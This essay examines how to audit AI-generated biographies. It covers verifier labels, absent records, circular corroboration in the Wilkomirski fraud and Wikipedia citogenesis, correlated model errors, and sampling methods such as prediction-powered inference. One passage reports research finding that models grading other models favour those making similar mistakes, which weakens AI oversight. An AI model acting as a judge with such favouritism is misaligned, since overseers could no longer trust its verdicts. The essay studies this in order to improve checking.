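Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't establish their conclusion that the model writes no more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that only the evidence becomes scarcer. As a subject becomes more obscure, evidence against false claims becomes scarce along with evidence for true ones. A model could therefore invent more and more details without raising the contradicted share, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts suggests that it would. Even if every verdict is right, the figures show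 only that between 56% and 99% of the claims six links from Bush are true.

They also calculate a score that leaves out claims with no result, which comes to 97% for the random sample. Tarrow's biography, with six claims supported, one contradicted and three not found, would score 86% this way instead of 60%. A model could do very well on this score by inventing things that nobody can check. But counting every unsettled claim as an error would mark true claims wrong whenever no record of them was found, so it is better to publish the shares of claims supported, contradicted and not found.

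The verifier also has to use the three labels correctly. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind. The reviewer judged that only 24 of the 99 claims were contradicted, so at least nine of the verifier's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong.

A verifier can also answer "not enough information" when the evidence would settle the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a system gave that answer for 30 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. It was right about six of them, but the correct answer for 19 was that the claim was false. Across three collections, the system made 62 errors on claims that the available evidence could settle, and in 56 of those it had all the necessary evidence. Rules that made it more willing to answer "not enough information" lost more correct verdicts on the real-world claims than they gained. A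 "not found" result may therefore mean that the verifier misread what it found, and a person should look at the retrieved pages before travelling anywhere.

The instructions in *OpenFC* (2026), another fact-checking system, use one label for claims that are too vague, claims with no reliable evidence, and claims with only indirect evidence, though only the last two give much reason to search further. They have a separate label for conflicting evidence, which would suit Bruno Grosjean's two arrival dates in Adelboden.

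### Private people, paper archives and other languages

The decisive records in both memoir cases were on paper, in a police basement and in Swiss offices, where a verifier limited to the web would not have found them. Most private people have even less written about them online, so a web search should usually find no record of a claim about them, whether the claim is true or false.

Scanning an archive makes its records easier to find, but a search can still miss them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a search system for digitised archives, where scanning software has often misread the text. If the software turned "Grosjean" into "Crosjean" throughout a register, an exact search for the correct name would miss every entry, another example of a shared flaw. The system is designed to let historians inspect each source and intervene at every step of the search.

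A record that seems to be missing may also exist in another language. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) compared 300 English Wikipedia biographies of women with articles about the same women in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. The English articles contained 31 claims on average and the others 89. Even if the other article repeated everything in the English one, about two thirds of its claims would be missing from English Wikipedia. The researchers deliberately favoured women with fuller articles in the other language, so the typical gap is smaller. But a verifier that checks only English sources would wrongly mark down a biography of any of these women for including the extra facts.

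Tests of models' knowledge show similar gaps between countries. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) gave 23 models questions about particular countries, in English and in a local language. As a group, the models did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of all questions, but on 34% of those about Ghana, 30% about Nigeria and 25% about Ethiopia. *ListQA* (2026) found that models of every size and from every developer it tested had learned less about Africa and Asia than about Europe and the Americas. These tests measure what models have learned, not what a verifier can find, but the results probably still indicate where d is low, because a country with little text for a model to learn from will also tend to have few pages for a verifier to retrieve.

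The best models have closed some of these gaps for well-documented history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96%, while the average student scored 44%. Six models scored lower on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points, but the gap was negligible for the top two. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (2025), the older GPT-4o answered questions on Lithuanian history well in every language tested, while small models did much worse.

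School exams cover facts that textbooks repeat, so a model's results on them reveal little about how well it would read a village register. But on one Polish question about the order in which sources were written, six of the eight models went by the events the sources described and overlooked the circumstances in which their authors wrote. This weakness matters when reading a register, because to estimate d, a checker has to think about who made the record, when, and what that person had reason to leave out.

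Models do worse on harder questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 expert questions about imperial China's civil service examinations and found that even the best struggled with complex research problems.

### When to send someone to the archive

Before searching, a checker should write down what record the claim would have left and where it would be. This can help distinguish between claims when a search finds nothing about either. For example, a web search for Arve Hjalmar Holmen might find nothing to support the claim that he has three sons or the claim that he killed two of them. The missing record is almost no evidence against the first claim, since families don't usually publish such details online. But a father's conviction for murdering two of his children would have been national news in Norway. If d, the chance that the search would find a record if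 the claim were true, is 0.99, an empty search lowers the probability of the second claim from 50% to about 1%, and an audit can fairly treat that result as evidence against it.

When d is low, the audit should report "not found" and list the places searched. Whether to send someone to an archive depends on how much better a search there would be. After the web search, the probability that Tarrow won her medal was 41%. Suppose the society has a list of medallists that is 95% likely to include her if she won. If her name is missing, the probability falls to about 3%, and if it is there, the claim is almost certainly true. No institution is likely to have recorded whether she spoke fluent Russian, so the audit should leave that claim as "not found" without sending anyone to an archive.

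A person in the archive can also find out whether d is as high as the checker assumed. Brewer reports the geologist Robert Stern's argument that if evidence of moving continents survives from before and after a certain period, its absence in between is probably genuine. Similarly, if a court's files survive for 1992 and 1994, a missing case from 1993 is stronger evidence that the case never existed than it would be in a patchy archive. A fire or flood could still have destroyed the 1993 files, and an archivist may know about it. *Chronos* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for historians, argues for collaboration over fully autonomous research, partly because interpreting primary sources takes expertise.

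Brewer also argues that a missing record can be worth acting on even when it is weak evidence, because it gives researchers a reason to test their assumptions about which records should have survived. For example, The Smoking Gun had good reason to make phone calls to Ohio after it failed to find a mugshot, even though the failed search proved very little.

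## When several sources are really one

A search that finds plenty of support can still mislead. Ten witnesses may agree because each learned the same thing separately, or because nine are repeating the tenth. By the spring of 1999 Wilkomirski had an impressive list of supporters, but almost everything they knew about his childhood came from him.

### The defence of 1999

The Nation published its defence of Wilkomirski shortly before 10 April 1999, when a mental-health association was due to give him an award for his work on children's memories of the Holocaust. The article's author thought the press had ignored the evidence in Wilkomirski's favour. Lea Balint said that The New York Times had never returned her calls and that 60 Minutes had interviewed her for three hours but used none of it.

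Some of this evidence concerned the Cracow orphanage, which Balint said Wilkomirski remembered accurately. Julius Lowinger, the former resident, confirmed the steps down to the Vistula, a Purim celebration, and an attack by a Polish mob that led to the home's closure. The director at the time also confirmed the attack. As for the journey to Switzerland, The Nation reported that a woman it called Sara Genislav had confirmed the identity of her mother, "Mrs. Grosz", who takes the boy out of Poland in the book.

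The article also cited documents about trains that had carried nearly 400 children from Majdanek to Auschwitz, directly or through other camps. Helena Kubica, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, confirmed that doctors at the camp had experimented on the blood and eyes of children who were not twins. Wilkomirski had long-term blood and eye disorders.

Nobody disputed that the orphanage, the mob and the experiments had existed. The question was whether Wilkomirski had been there, and none of the witnesses remembered him. Their accounts understandably persuaded people, because the witnesses had different backgrounds and no obvious reason to lie, and most of what they said was true.

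### How each witness could have known

Balint met Wilkomirski in October 1993, at a conference of child survivors in Israel. According to Lappin, he told Balint some Cracow street names, a few details of an orphanage, and the name of an older girl who had looked after him there. She later found the girl's name in her lists of children who had survived in Poland. She took this as confirmation, although the girl, by then an adult, did not remember him.

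This was apparently the woman he calls Mila in the book. Lappin believes that he knew her in Zurich, when they were both adults, and that he may first have heard about the orphanage from her. If so, the lists confirmed only that Mila had been there, and the friendship would explain how he knew about the place. He also picked out the wrong building as his old orphanage in an Israeli television documentary that Balint had invited him to join.

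Lowinger was a good witness to the orphanage, but he first met Wilkomirski in 1994, after Wilkomirski had talked to Balint and written his manuscript. J. Weekly reports that Wilkomirski tracked down other child survivors while working on the book and drew on their memories. A survivor who recognised his own childhood in Wilkomirski's account may therefore have been hearing another survivor's memories. The director's evidence is limited in the same way, since according to Peeters, the director, staff and residents did not remember the boy.

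Kubica's evidence is weaker still, because the book never names Auschwitz. *Sprawa Fragmentów... Binjamina Wilkomirskiego* (Iwanow, 2014) reports that Wilkomirski began to identify the second camp as Auschwitz only some time after the book came out. A historian can confirm that such experiments took place, but someone who has only read about them can attribute an illness to them as easily as someone who underwent them.

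The supposed confirmation of "Frau Grosz" was closer to a denial. Lappin telephoned the daughter, whose name she spells Geneslaw. Geneslaw had been in the orphanage at the age of nine, and Wilkomirski's description of a woman who talked gently to children had reminded her of her mother. But she had also told Wilkomirski that it would have been "utterly impossible" for her mother to leave Poland and travel to Switzerland at that time. He asked for a photograph anyway, then telephoned in great excitement to say that he recognised the woman and to ask if he could keep the photograph by his bed. Wilkomirski, Balint and Suhrkamp all later cited the identification in the book's defence.

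Geneslaw had come forward after the documentary, and so had the family of Yaakov Maroco, a Polish Jew who had lost his first wife and a two-year-old son called Binjamin in Majdanek. A former sister-in-law of Maroco's saw the programme and thought Wilkomirski looked like her husband's relatives. After the DNA test showed that the two men were not father and son, Maroco, who was Orthodox, consulted his rabbis, who told him he could still think of Wilkomirski as his son. In April 1995 film crews recorded the two men embracing at an Israeli airport.

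Maroco's widow told Lappin that her husband knew very well that Wilkomirski was not his son, though anyone who saw that reunion on the news might have counted Maroco as a witness. Wilkomirski seems to have been less willing to give up the idea that Maroco was his father. He wrote to Maroco that he didn't care about blood tests because there were "too many connections." He had lists of more than a thousand children who survived in Poland, and none was called Benjamin, so he thought it unlikely that Majdanek had held two boys of that name in 1943. But a list of survivors can't show how common a name was among children who mostly died. By his own account the lists were also incomplete, since he was not on them either.

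Two of his best-known supporters thus came from a single broadcast, which Balint had helped to arrange because she already believed him. With so many people watching, it is not surprising that one had a mother called Gross and another noticed a family resemblance. The surname Wilkomirski had a similar effect in America. Richmond describes a roomful of descendants of Wilkomirskis of Riga who gathered in New York to welcome him, and the mother of the journalist Blake Eskin embraced him as a cousin. Their link to him was a surname he said he had learned from a woman who then disappeared from his life.

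Suhrkamp had relied on much the same people in 1995. Iwanow, who draws on Maechler's investigation, lists more letters of support than Shibasaki does. Besides the therapist and Bernstein, the writers included Balint, Lowinger and the interpreter from Wilkomirski's trips to Poland, who passed on a Holocaust researcher's opinion. The publisher and the agent also wanted a statement from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, which confirmed only that Wilkomirski had recorded his memories for its archive and was searching for his parents. Anyone in 1999 who treated the leading publisher's investigation and The Nation's account of Balint and Lowinger as separate support for the story would have counted the same two people twice.

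### Memories assembled from history

Historical research could also appear to confirm Wilkomirski's story because he had used it to build the story. Peeters repeats his account that, after his adoptive parents died in 1986, he found a book in their house on the psychological treatment of children who had been in concentration camps. Wilkomirski said that his adoptive father had underlined symptoms and place names in it, that the symptoms matched his own behaviour, and that the places formed a route from Riga to Majdanek and Auschwitz when he marked them on a map.

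Wilkomirski presented this as a discovery about his past, but *Fragments* describes the same route, and he may have taken it from the book. Only he could say what he remembered before he read it.

His work with Bernstein carried the same risk. The Nation praised the two men for helping child survivors recover an identity by checking fragments of memory against history. But in a passage that Gross and Hoffman quote, Ganzfried objects that the method treats people by attaching "the appropriate facts and locales out of actual history" to their scraps of memory. If a patient vaguely remembers a frightening farm and a therapist or a book supplies a suitable part of Poland, a historian who confirms that the place existed is confirming what the therapist or book supplied. *Wilkomirski the victim* (Maechler, 2001) also gives other people a fundamental role in how the false story developed.

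### Laura Grabowski

None of these supporters remembered Wilkomirski in a camp, but Laura Grabowski eventually said she did. *The Prodigal Witch IX* (2011), a post on the blog Swallowing the Camel, tells her story using books by Maechler and Eskin and an article in the Christian magazine Cornerstone.

Grabowski joined a group for child Holocaust survivors in Los Angeles in the summer of 1997. She said she had been in Auschwitz until she was five and then in an orphanage in Cracow. She and Wilkomirski began writing to each other that year and found similarities. They were the same age, both had blood diseases that they blamed on medical experiments, and both said camp doctors had broken their tailbones. In April 1998 they performed together at a synagogue in Beverly Hills while the BBC filmed. Wilkomirski said he recognised her white-blonde hair. Grabowski did not remember him at first but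 told the BBC, "He's my Binje, that's all I know."

(Richmond says that the two could not remember each other. His article is a review of Eskin's book, which the blog also uses, so at least one of them has probably misreported their common source.)

Three writers for Cornerstone, Bob and Gretchen Passantino and Jon Trott, had exposed this woman before. Under the name Lauren Stratford, she had published *Satan's Underground*, a memoir in which a satanic cult sacrifices one of her children. The book had sold more than 130,000 copies, according to Christianity Today's *Publisher Withdraws Satanism Story* (1990). In October 1999 the same writers reported that Grabowski was Stratford and that her original name was Laurel Willson. Documents signed by Grabowski gave Willson's Social Security number and address. Willson was born in Tacoma, Washington, in 1941, and her adoptive parents began adopting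 her within days. Her sister had photographs of the two together as little girls.

Swallowing the Camel concludes that Willson took information from *Fragments*, including the orphanage in Cracow. If so, her agreement with the book was not evidence for it, because she had read it first. Wilkomirski in turn was helping her to reconstruct her memories, according to a local Jewish newspaper. Each could vouch for the other's story, although neither had been in Auschwitz as a child.

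Wilkomirski's claimed memory of Laura Grabowski is also evidence about him. A real survivor might confuse one blonde girl with another after fifty years, but he described Laura hand in hand with a little friend called Ana, who was a character in Grabowski's story. Grabowski had asked a historian travelling to Auschwitz in 1998 to leave a pair of pink sandals there in Ana's memory. Since Grabowski, whose real name was Willson, had spent the war in America, Wilkomirski most likely learned about Ana from her. Whether he was lying or had come to believe it, he was presenting a detail from someone else's invention as his own memory.

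### What a second witness is worth

The value of an extra witness is easy to calculate if the witnesses are independent. Suppose a checker starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a story is true, a probability of 9%. A witness then supports it, and such a witness is five times as likely to speak up if the story is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 10, or 33%. A second independent witness of the same quality multiplies them by five again:

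(1/10) × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%

If the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 33%, even after a hundred repetitions. A third independent witness would raise it to 93%.

Usually a checker doesn't know whether the second witness is repeating the first. Suppose that an independent witness would speak up half the time if the story is true and a tenth of the time if it is false, and that a witness who copies always speaks up. If c is the chance of copying, the second witness multiplies the odds by:

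(c + 0.5(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Chance that the second witness is copying | Probability that the story is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 33% |

Even a one in five chance that the second witness copied removes about half of what that witness would have added, because copying makes the witness likely to support the story whether or not it is true.

Even an independent witness adds little support for a claim if he is confirming something else. Lowinger had his own knowledge of the steps to the river. Suppose a boy who had lived in the orphanage would later describe such details correctly 90% of the time, and a man who had visited Cracow and questioned survivors would do so 80% of the time. Lowinger's confirmation then multiplies the odds that Wilkomirski lived there by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 9% to 10%.

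### A minister's extra name

**Circular corroboration** is apparent agreement between sources that draw on one another or on the account being checked. Wilkomirski's supporters took years to produce it, but on the web it can happen overnight. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, somebody added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on the German Wikipedia, and later described the prank to BILDblog, a website that monitors the German press. Several news organisations, including Bild and Spiegel Online, published the false name. When Wikipedia's editors wanted evidence for it, Spiegel Online's article became the source.

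The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. An ordinary check would not have caught the error, because the article existed, was about the right man and contained the name. It became obvious only when people compared dates. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, so anyone could see that "Wilhelm" had appeared there before it appeared in the newspapers.

Language models can start the same process without a prankster. Suppose a model invents a Royal Horticultural Society medal for Edith Tarrow, the imaginary botanist. Somebody then sells a machine-written biography of Tarrow, like the one of herself that Kashmir Hill found on Amazon. The biography includes the medal, and two gardening websites copy the claim. A verifier that searches for the medal now finds three pages that mention it and none that contradict it. VeriScore's scoring doesn't check whether such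 pages share an origin.

Obscure people are especially vulnerable to this because a few invented pages can outnumber the real ones. If a website published the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski's model wrote, and other sites copied it, a later web search could find "support" for many claims that Wikipedia had left unsettled, even though no one had learned anything new about those claims.

### Encyclopedias written by models

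Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its own model, in October 2025. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that it had asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and that the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One subject was Richard Evans, the historian who gave expert evidence against the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT repeated details about Evans's work on that case that the newspaper had already shown to be false.

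The Guardian chose its own questions, so its count of nine citations doesn't show how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The newspaper also found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not on some well-known ones where the encyclopedia had a reputation for errors. This is worrying for biography, because readers are least able to notice a mistake about a person few others have written about.

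A checker can use a machine-written article to find the sources it cites, such as a birth register. But neither the article nor a chatbot's answer that cites it should count as a separate source for the date of birth.

### Invented victims

In 2025 the Auschwitz museum warned the public about Facebook pages that published AI-generated pictures of Holocaust victims. Some pages copied the museum's own posts about real people and replaced their photographs with AI-generated ones. Other pages also invented the people. In January 2026 a group of German memorials asked social media companies in an open letter to act against such content and stop its makers from profiting from it.

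These two kinds of post need different checks. When the person is real, a checker will find the name and dates in the museum's records, which could make the false photograph look genuine, so the checker has to trace it separately. A search for an invented person's name should find nothing, but an empty search doesn't prove that the person was invented. Yad Vashem announced in November 2025 that it had identified five million of the roughly six million Jewish victims. If an average victim has a five in six chance of being in its records, an empty search lowers a 50% probability that the person existed to 14%. An empty search would be weaker evidence in the case of a small child, who was less likely to leave a record.

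The US Holocaust Memorial Museum interviewed Wilkomirski in September 1997 and recorded his false testimony on six video cassettes. As Gross and Hoffman point out, interviewers for survivors' testimony projects don't correct even obvious mistakes. There are good reasons to let survivors speak without interruption, but it means that an archived recording only repeats the speaker's account and can't be used to check it.

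In November 2002 the museum moved the interview from its permanent collection to its institutional archives. The catalogue entry is still public, and it gives his real name and birthplace and states that his entire testimony was fraudulent. This seems better than deleting the entry, because anyone who finds a quotation from the interview elsewhere can trace it to the entry and learn that it is false. When a social media company deletes an invented victim's story, copies of the story remain, but the explanation that it was false may disappear.

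### Is a second model a second source?

Auditors often have one model check another, so it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If an obituary with a wrong date appears on many websites, several models may learn that date.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even between models from different companies.

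Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong answers at random, they will both be right 64% of the time and agree on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so when they agree, they will be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions. Both are wrong 12% of the time, and in 60% of those cases they give the same wrong answer. They will then both be right 72% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, so when they agree, they will be wrong about 9% of the time. A second opinion still helps, since one model alone would be wrong 20% of the time, but the error rate when the models agree is more than four times what a checker who assumed independence would expect.

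A model that grades other models can also be biased towards those that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

Most of these tests had fixed answer options, so the figures may not carry over to biographies. Giving the verifier documents should also help a good deal. If it reads Tarrow's birth year in a register, the evidence comes from the register, and the verifier only has to read it correctly. The risk is greater when the document is ambiguous or missing and the verifier falls back on what it learned in training. Requiring it to quote the passage that supports each verdict makes this fallback easier to notice. But if the verifier searches the web and finds an article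 based on another model's output, even an accurate quotation won't make the evidence independent.

### Tracing a claim to its earliest source

A checker who finds several sources for a claim can work backwards through them:

1. Write down exactly what each source confirms. Lowinger confirmed the steps to the Vistula, not that Wilkomirski had lived nearby.
2. Find out how each source knew. A person may have seen the event, read about it or heard about it from the subject. For a web page, follow its citations until they reach a record, a witness or a dead end.
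3. Put the sources in order of date, using page histories and web archives where they exist. A source that appeared after the disputed account may have copied it, as Grabowski did. An earlier source can't have copied the published account, but its author may still have heard the story from the same person.
4. Look for shared mistakes and odd details. Several newspapers could correctly list a minister's real names without copying one another, but they are very unlikely to have invented the same "Wilhelm" separately.
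5. Group the sources by origin and count each group once. If the origin is the account itself or a model's unsupported answer, that group adds nothing. If the origin is unknown, assume some chance of copying instead of full independence.
6. Look for at least one record or witness outside all the groups that depend on the subject, as Ganzfried did when he found the Swiss papers.

The DNA test that identified Wilkomirski shows why grouping sources matters even when a claim is true. Shibasaki and Peeters disagree about which relative on his father's side the laboratory compared him with, while Swallowing the Camel says it was his mother, Yvonne Grosjean, who had died in 1981. All three describe the test ordered by the Zurich prosecutors, so their agreement that he was Bruno Grosjean counts as one piece of evidence, though a very strong one. A checker can't determine whose sample the laboratory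 used by counting sources and would need the laboratory's report.

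## Choosing what to check when there are millions of accounts

Prosecutors could order a DNA test for Wilkomirski, and three journalists could spend six weeks investigating Frey's arrests, because each case concerned one famous book. Chatbots write far more life stories than anyone could examine that way, most of them for a single reader, so an auditor has to choose the few claims that a person should check. The right choice depends on whether the auditor wants to measure how often a model is wrong or to vouch for one account of one person.

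### What a check costs

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired a professional firm to check 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. Three people judged each claim separately, using web pages that a program had already collected, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking a biography with 30 claims would cost $225, and checking a million such biographies would cost $225 million. These figures don't cover telephone calls to sources.

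Checking by machine is much cheaper. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared medical claims with evidence in 27,751 requests for $149.82, or about half a cent each. At that rate, the million biographies would cost roughly $160,000. But this covers only reading the evidence, and finding it can cost more. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of services that look for people matching a description, puts the cost of verifying the results at 86 cents per query. Web search accounted for 75 cents of that, and the model that read the pages for 11. The searches took about 50 seconds per query for each service.

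A verifier can save money by reusing what it finds. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, counted the searches that earlier systems ran for each answer they checked, from about 16 for VeriFastScore to 107 for SAFE. Their own system, EAVer, needs about three. It groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when it is unsure of a group, and keeps short notes on the results for later claims. But a model can be confident about a wrong birthday, and EAVer may then skip the search that would have exposed the error.

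Checking still costs more than writing. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote false news articles and an AI agent checked them. Checking the articles cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing them. Cheaper verifiers will help, but auditors will still have to choose which accounts to check.

### Sampling claims at random

An auditor who wants a model's error rate doesn't need to check most of its claims. Suppose the auditor lists 100,000 claims from a model's biographies and draws 400 at random, and people find that 8% of those are false. The 95% margin of error is about:

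1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share found false and n is the number checked. Here it comes to 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 11%. The total number of claims does not appear in the formula. A random 400 would do almost exactly as well for a hundred million claims.

If the checkers find no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. After n random checks without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 claims. This works because if 1% of claims were false, the chance of drawing 300 true ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

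Both calculations require a random draw from all the claims. It is more convenient to take ten biographies and check all 30 claims in each, but this is much less informative, because a biography that merges two people may contain a dozen errors and the next one none. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per biography and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same biography. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, and 300 claims from ten biographies are worth only about 77 independent ones. Finding no errors would then put the rate below about 4%, not 1%.

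Unsettled claims weaken the bound too. If 270 of the 300 are supported and 30 are not found in the sources, the auditor has found no errors, but as many as 10% of the sample could be false. The rule of three then limits only the share of claims that a checker could show to be false.

Stratified sampling helps when the auditor already knows where errors are likely. The auditor divides the claims into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by the groups' sizes. The obvious way to divide claims in biographies is by how well known the subject is, since FActScore found a large difference in accuracy between famous and obscure people. If 90,000 of the 100,000 claims concern well-known people and 2% of those are false, while the other 10,000 concern obscure people and 30% of those are false, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

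A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 claims about obscure people, so the margin of error for that group would be 14 points. Taking 200 from each group reduces that margin to 6 points and slightly improves the overall estimate. The overall estimate must then weight each group by its share of all claims, because a plain average of the two groups would give 16%, more than three times the true figure.

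### Correcting a cheap verifier

A verifier can process all 100,000 claims, but it makes mistakes, and more claims won't correct a tendency to be too strict or too lenient. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the verifier's large number of verdicts with a small number of human ones. One way to write it is:

estimate = h + λ(V − v)

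V is the share of all claims that the verifier marks false. People then check a random sample of claims. In that sample, v is the share the verifier marks false and h is the share people find false. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the verifier, and is 1 in the original version.

If the verifier marks 12% of the 100,000 claims false, and people check a random sample of 400 in which it also marks 12% false, they may find that only 8% are false. The estimate for all the claims is then 8% + (12% − 12%) = 8%, which corrects the verifier's overestimate of four percentage points.

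In this case people would have reached the same 8% without the verifier. Its value is clearer when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the verifier marks 15% of the sample false, but only 12% of all the claims. The sample probably contains more than its share of false claims, so if people find 10% of it false, the estimate is 10% + (12% − 15%) = 7%.

How much this narrows the margin depends on whether the verifier and the people object to the same claims. In the sample of 400, the verifier marks 48 claims false and people find 32. The table compares a verifier that caught all 32 with one that caught only half of them:

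| False claims the verifier caught | Margin, people alone | Margin, λ = 1 | Margin, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 16 of 32 | 2.7 points | 3.4 points | 2.5 points |

The weaker verifier makes the estimate worse if the auditor trusts it fully. A later version of the method avoids this by setting the verifier's weight, λ, from the data, so that a poor verifier counts for less. The better verifier gives a margin of 1.6 points. Without it, people would need to check about 1,100 claims to reach the same margin, so it saves about 700 human checks, or more than $5,000 at the price Niwa and colleagues paid.

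Running it on all 100,000 claims could use up that saving, since searches at five cents a claim would cost $5,000. A random sample of 10,000 would cost a tenth as much and widen the margin only to about 1.7 points.

The method fails if people check only the claims that the verifier marked false, because they never see the errors it missed. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two researchers with web access checked 109 claims from English biographies and agreed on 88% of them, while a model's verdicts matched the human ones on 76%. The two researchers disagreed on 12% of the claims, a larger share than the 8% that were false in the example. An auditor who wants a precise rate should have at least two people check each sampled claim and a third settle their disagreements.

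It is still worth having people check a sample. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that models judging biographies often disagreed with one another, and that Google's model was consistently more generous than either of OpenAI's two. Without human checks, an auditor could lower a model's apparent error rate just by changing the judge.

### The biographies of 524 computer scientists

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to biographies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one for each of 524 computer scientists, and the researchers compared each biography with a list of facts collected for an earlier study, to estimate the share of pairs that were consistent. For example, a biography gives 1945 as the year Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs, but the list of facts gives 1946, so that pair counts as inconsistent.

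The cheap verifier was a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. One to three copies of it each produced reasoning about a pair, and another copy used their answers to produce a verdict. If that verdict was uncertain, the first copies could answer again in a new round, with one another's answers as input. An extra copy improved the verdicts more than an extra round did, but both added to the cost, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between more verdicts and better ones.

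The researchers' method, MultiPPI, uses a fully labelled sample to estimate how closely each arrangement's verdicts track the correct ones, then calculates how many verdicts to buy from each. With 250 labelled pairs and half a million simulated trials, it had a lower error at every budget than the correct labels alone, any single arrangement, or all the arrangements together. Its 95% intervals were slightly too narrow at the largest budgets, where they contained the right answer about 94% of the time.

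However, the "correct" labels were majority votes among five answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies, rather than human judgments. The researchers justify this with the earlier study, in which ChatGPT's answers matched people's on more than 95% of 100 samples. So the experiment is good evidence that the statistics work, but its result estimates how Gemini would label its own biographies. The experiment also tests only the facts on the list, so if a biography gave Hamming an invented prison sentence, the score might not change.

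### Why a low error rate does not clear anyone's biography

Holmen would learn little from an accurate estimate of ChatGPT's error rate. If 2% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that a biography with 30 claims contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Errors in the same biography are rarely independent. If 2% of claims are false and each biography makes 30 claims, a biography has 0.6 errors on average. Then 60% of biographies would contain an error if none had more than one, but only 2% would if every biography with an error were entirely false. The same error rate could describe a model that gets small things wrong about most people or one that occasionally invents a whole life, and the second is worse for the person it happens to.

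Running a verifier on a biography is of limited help. If a verifier catches half of all false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, then among 10,000 claims, 200 of them false, it will flag 100 false claims and 490 true ones. Only about one in six flagged claims is false. If errors are independent, a 30-claim biography has a 45% chance of containing an error before the check, and still has a 27% chance if the verifier flags nothing.

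It is reasonable to assume that a checker catches half of the errors. When Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with older systems, VeriScore accepted 55% of the unsupported claims in one collection and 50% in another, while the best version of EAVer accepted 42% and 36%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, raises the problem of false alarms. It recommends that, when errors are rare, such programs be used mainly where a person reviews what they flag.

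A flag is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't establish that the claim is false. To vouch for one biography, a person has to check its claims, starting with those where a mistake would matter most.

### Which claims to check first

Fact-checkers already choose this way. Teresa Dapp, who heads the fact-checking team at the German news agency dpa, told Leuschner (2026) that the work involves sorting claims by whether anyone can verify them. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, the British charity Full Fact has software that scans headlines, broadcasts and social media and flags the claims most likely to mislead or cause harm. Huang and colleagues use both criteria in their scoring, along with how authoritative an article looks and how much work it would take to check.

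For a biography it makes sense to add the claim's weight in the story, meaning how much else would fall if it were false. The Smoking Gun's choice of Frey's arrests did well on all three counts. Here is how they might apply to claims about Edith Tarrow, the invented botanist:

| Claim | Harm if false | Record or witness | Weight in the story | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicted her of fraud | High | Court file | Explains why she lost her post | Check first |
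| A living former student called her a thief | High, for both women | The student | Supports the fraud story | Telephone the student |
| She died in 1971 | Low | Death register | Rules out any later event | Check, since it is quick |
| She spoke fluent Russian | Low | Probably none | None | Leave as "not found" |

Crimes, deaths and quotations will often come near the top of such a list. A false crime can ruin someone, a death usually leaves a record, and a quotation has a speaker who may be able to deny it. A checker with many claims to rank can make the comparison explicit:

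priority = chance the claim is false × harm × chance a check settles it / hours needed

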